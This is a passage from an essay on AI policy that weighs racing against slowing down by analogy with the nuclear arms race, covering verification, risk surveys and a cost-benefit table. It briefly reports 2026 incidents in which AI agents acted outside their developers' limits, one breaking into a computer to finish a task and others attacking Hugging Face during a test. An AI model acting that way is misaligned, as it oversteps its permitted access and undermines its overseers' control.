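3. They confirm that a developer's test results are genuine.

The first task is the easiest. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would gather chips into monitored centres. It assumes that intelligence agencies already know where the large data centres are, but smaller ones would be harder to find.

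*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, ranging from security features inside the chips to protection for whistleblowers. If each layer independently had an even chance of exposing a secret training run, the run would have a 1 in 64 chance of escaping all six. But a government that controls the building, the staff and the electricity supply might defeat several layers at once. Inspection rights also do little to expose cheating if nobody uses them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected violator, but none has ever done so.

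A limit on chips would have the same weakness as SALT I's limit on missile launchers, because each chip could do more over time. If better methods each year halved the computing power needed for a given result, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of eight times as much training after three years as at the start.

Finished models are even harder to control, because they are files that people can copy. A country that deletes a model may still have another copy, whereas destroying a missile leaves it with one fewer. Many developers also publish their models for anyone to download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best of these have been only about four months behind the best private models.

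Weak verification makes it riskier to rely on a Chinese promise, which is a reason for the United States to move fast. This risk matters much less if the United States slows down only as far as its lead allows, because that policy would not depend on any promise from China.

### Private companies build it

Private contractors helped make American bombs, but the government owned the bombs and decided how many to build. AI companies largely decide for themselves what to train and when to sell it. They would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry, because they compete with each other for customers and investors.

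On the other hand, a government can slow its own companies by law, which it could never do to a foreign arsenal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that, at least in the short term, American regulation could control the most advanced work without fear that it would happen elsewhere. Chinese companies also have less money to exploit a pause. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

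Companies are also bad at keeping secrets. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies got past even the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, since rivals would be too close behind to leave them much time.

The politics have also changed. In 1949 scientific advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb and the president overruled them. In 2026 three of the companies in the AI race, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, supported some form of slowdown, but El Financiero found neither the US nor the Chinese government willing to pursue one.

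### Nobody agrees on the danger

By the mid-1950s it was clear that hydrogen bombs worked, though nobody could say how likely a war was. With AI, experts disagree about whether the worst disaster is even possible.

In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. When they asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, although this outcome is included in the first and so cannot be more likely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction through AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, gave 0.38%. These figures are guesses made before the much more capable systems of 2026.

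That year, AI agents at more than one company acted outside the limits their developers had set. Suppose someone had previously thought there was a 10% chance that developers cannot reliably control their most capable systems. Suppose also that such incidents were 90% likely if developers lack this control and 20% likely if they have it. That person should now raise the estimate to about 33%. The incidents still fall far short of showing that AI will kill or overpower everyone. An agent that breaks into a computer to complete a task may have no goal beyond that task, and people stopped these agents.

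Nuclear powers never fought a small nuclear war that others could learn from, but AI systems fail in small ways often enough for researchers to study the failures. This is a reason to slow down for long enough to learn from them. It does little to persuade someone who agrees with the superforecasters, who would expect hardly any risk to remove.

### The inequality with AI in it

For AI, the comparison of expected losses needs an extra term for the benefits that restraint delays. Slowing down is better than racing if:

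(fall in the chance of AI catastrophe) × (loss from catastrophe) > (rise in the chance of Chinese domination) × (loss from domination) + (benefits lost through delay)

On the same scale as for Soviet rule, where a free century is worth 10, extinction loses 10,000, a century of domination 9 and permanent domination 9,000. Suppose that a two-year slowdown cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone from 5% to 4%, raises the chance of Chinese domination from 2% to 12%, and delays benefits worth 0.2, or as much as two years of free life. All these numbers are invented. The first row of the table assumes that domination would last a century, and each other row changes one assumption:

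| Assumption changed | Expected loss that slowing avoids | Expected loss that slowing adds | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.1 | Slowing |
| The delayed benefits are worth ten times as much | 100 | 2.9 | Slowing |
| China races on, so slowing removes only a fifth as much risk | 20 | 1.1 | Slowing |
| The chance of catastrophe is a tenth as large | 10 | 1.1 | Slowing |
| Domination has a 10% chance of being permanent | 100 | 91 | Slowing, but only just |
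| Domination is certain to be permanent | 100 | 900 | Racing |

Whether domination would be permanent affects the choice to race more than any other assumption. Permanence makes domination 1,000 times as bad, while the highest median estimate of catastrophe is less than 30 times the lowest. With these numbers, racing is the better policy if the chance that domination would be permanent is above about 11%. Permanence would have mattered just as much in the Soviet case, but people have better reason to think that AI could make domination permanent.

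The size of the American lead then matters a great deal. If the lead were large enough that slowing down raised the chance of Chinese domination by one point instead of ten, the added loss in the fifth row would fall from 91 to about 9. Slowing down would then be better even if the chance of catastrophe were only a tenth as large. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that an American winner would dominate permanently, which would weaken the case for racing.

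If we count only people alive today, and they have about fifty years left on average, the loss from extinction falls from 10,000 to 5, while the loss from the same delay in benefits is still 0.2. Slowing down would then have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than four percentage points to be worthwhile, even if China posed no threat. On this view, the civilian benefits of AI may be the most important difference between AI and the bomb.

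### What the comparison gets right

Americans still exaggerate their rival's progress, as they did with the missile gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind. Such figures depend heavily on the test. CAISI found DeepSeek's model six points behind the best American one on a set of science questions, but 34 points behind on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of two months instead of eight.

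In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines several other claims that China is about to catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its companies are short of advanced chips, which more electricity cannot replace. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian thinks that people mistake the Chinese government's ambitions for achievements, much as Americans once believed Khrushchev's boasts about missiles. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let them slow down, nobody had a clear answer. But American intelligence also underestimated the Soviet missile force in the 1960s, so China's modest lag today doesn't guarantee that it will still be behind next year.

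There are often options between racing and stopping, just as there were between nuclear war and Soviet domination. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. ChinaTalk considers two policies in between. A government could limit the computing power that companies use or how far they automate their research, which would give up some of the American lead but probably not all of it. Or it could make companies test new models for longer before releasing them. If they held models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy in the meantime, so the gap might hardly change. But delaying release does not make a model safer inside the company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

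Rivals can still share an interest in avoiding accidents. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the regional summit there that day, Trump also said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

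The nuclear record suggests that cooperation might begin with information that exposes few secrets. Hatz cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries needed much more trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because sharing it could expose their secrets. A warning about an escaped AI agent reveals little about how a company built the agent, so the two governments could probably exchange warnings long before either would let the other inspect a training run.
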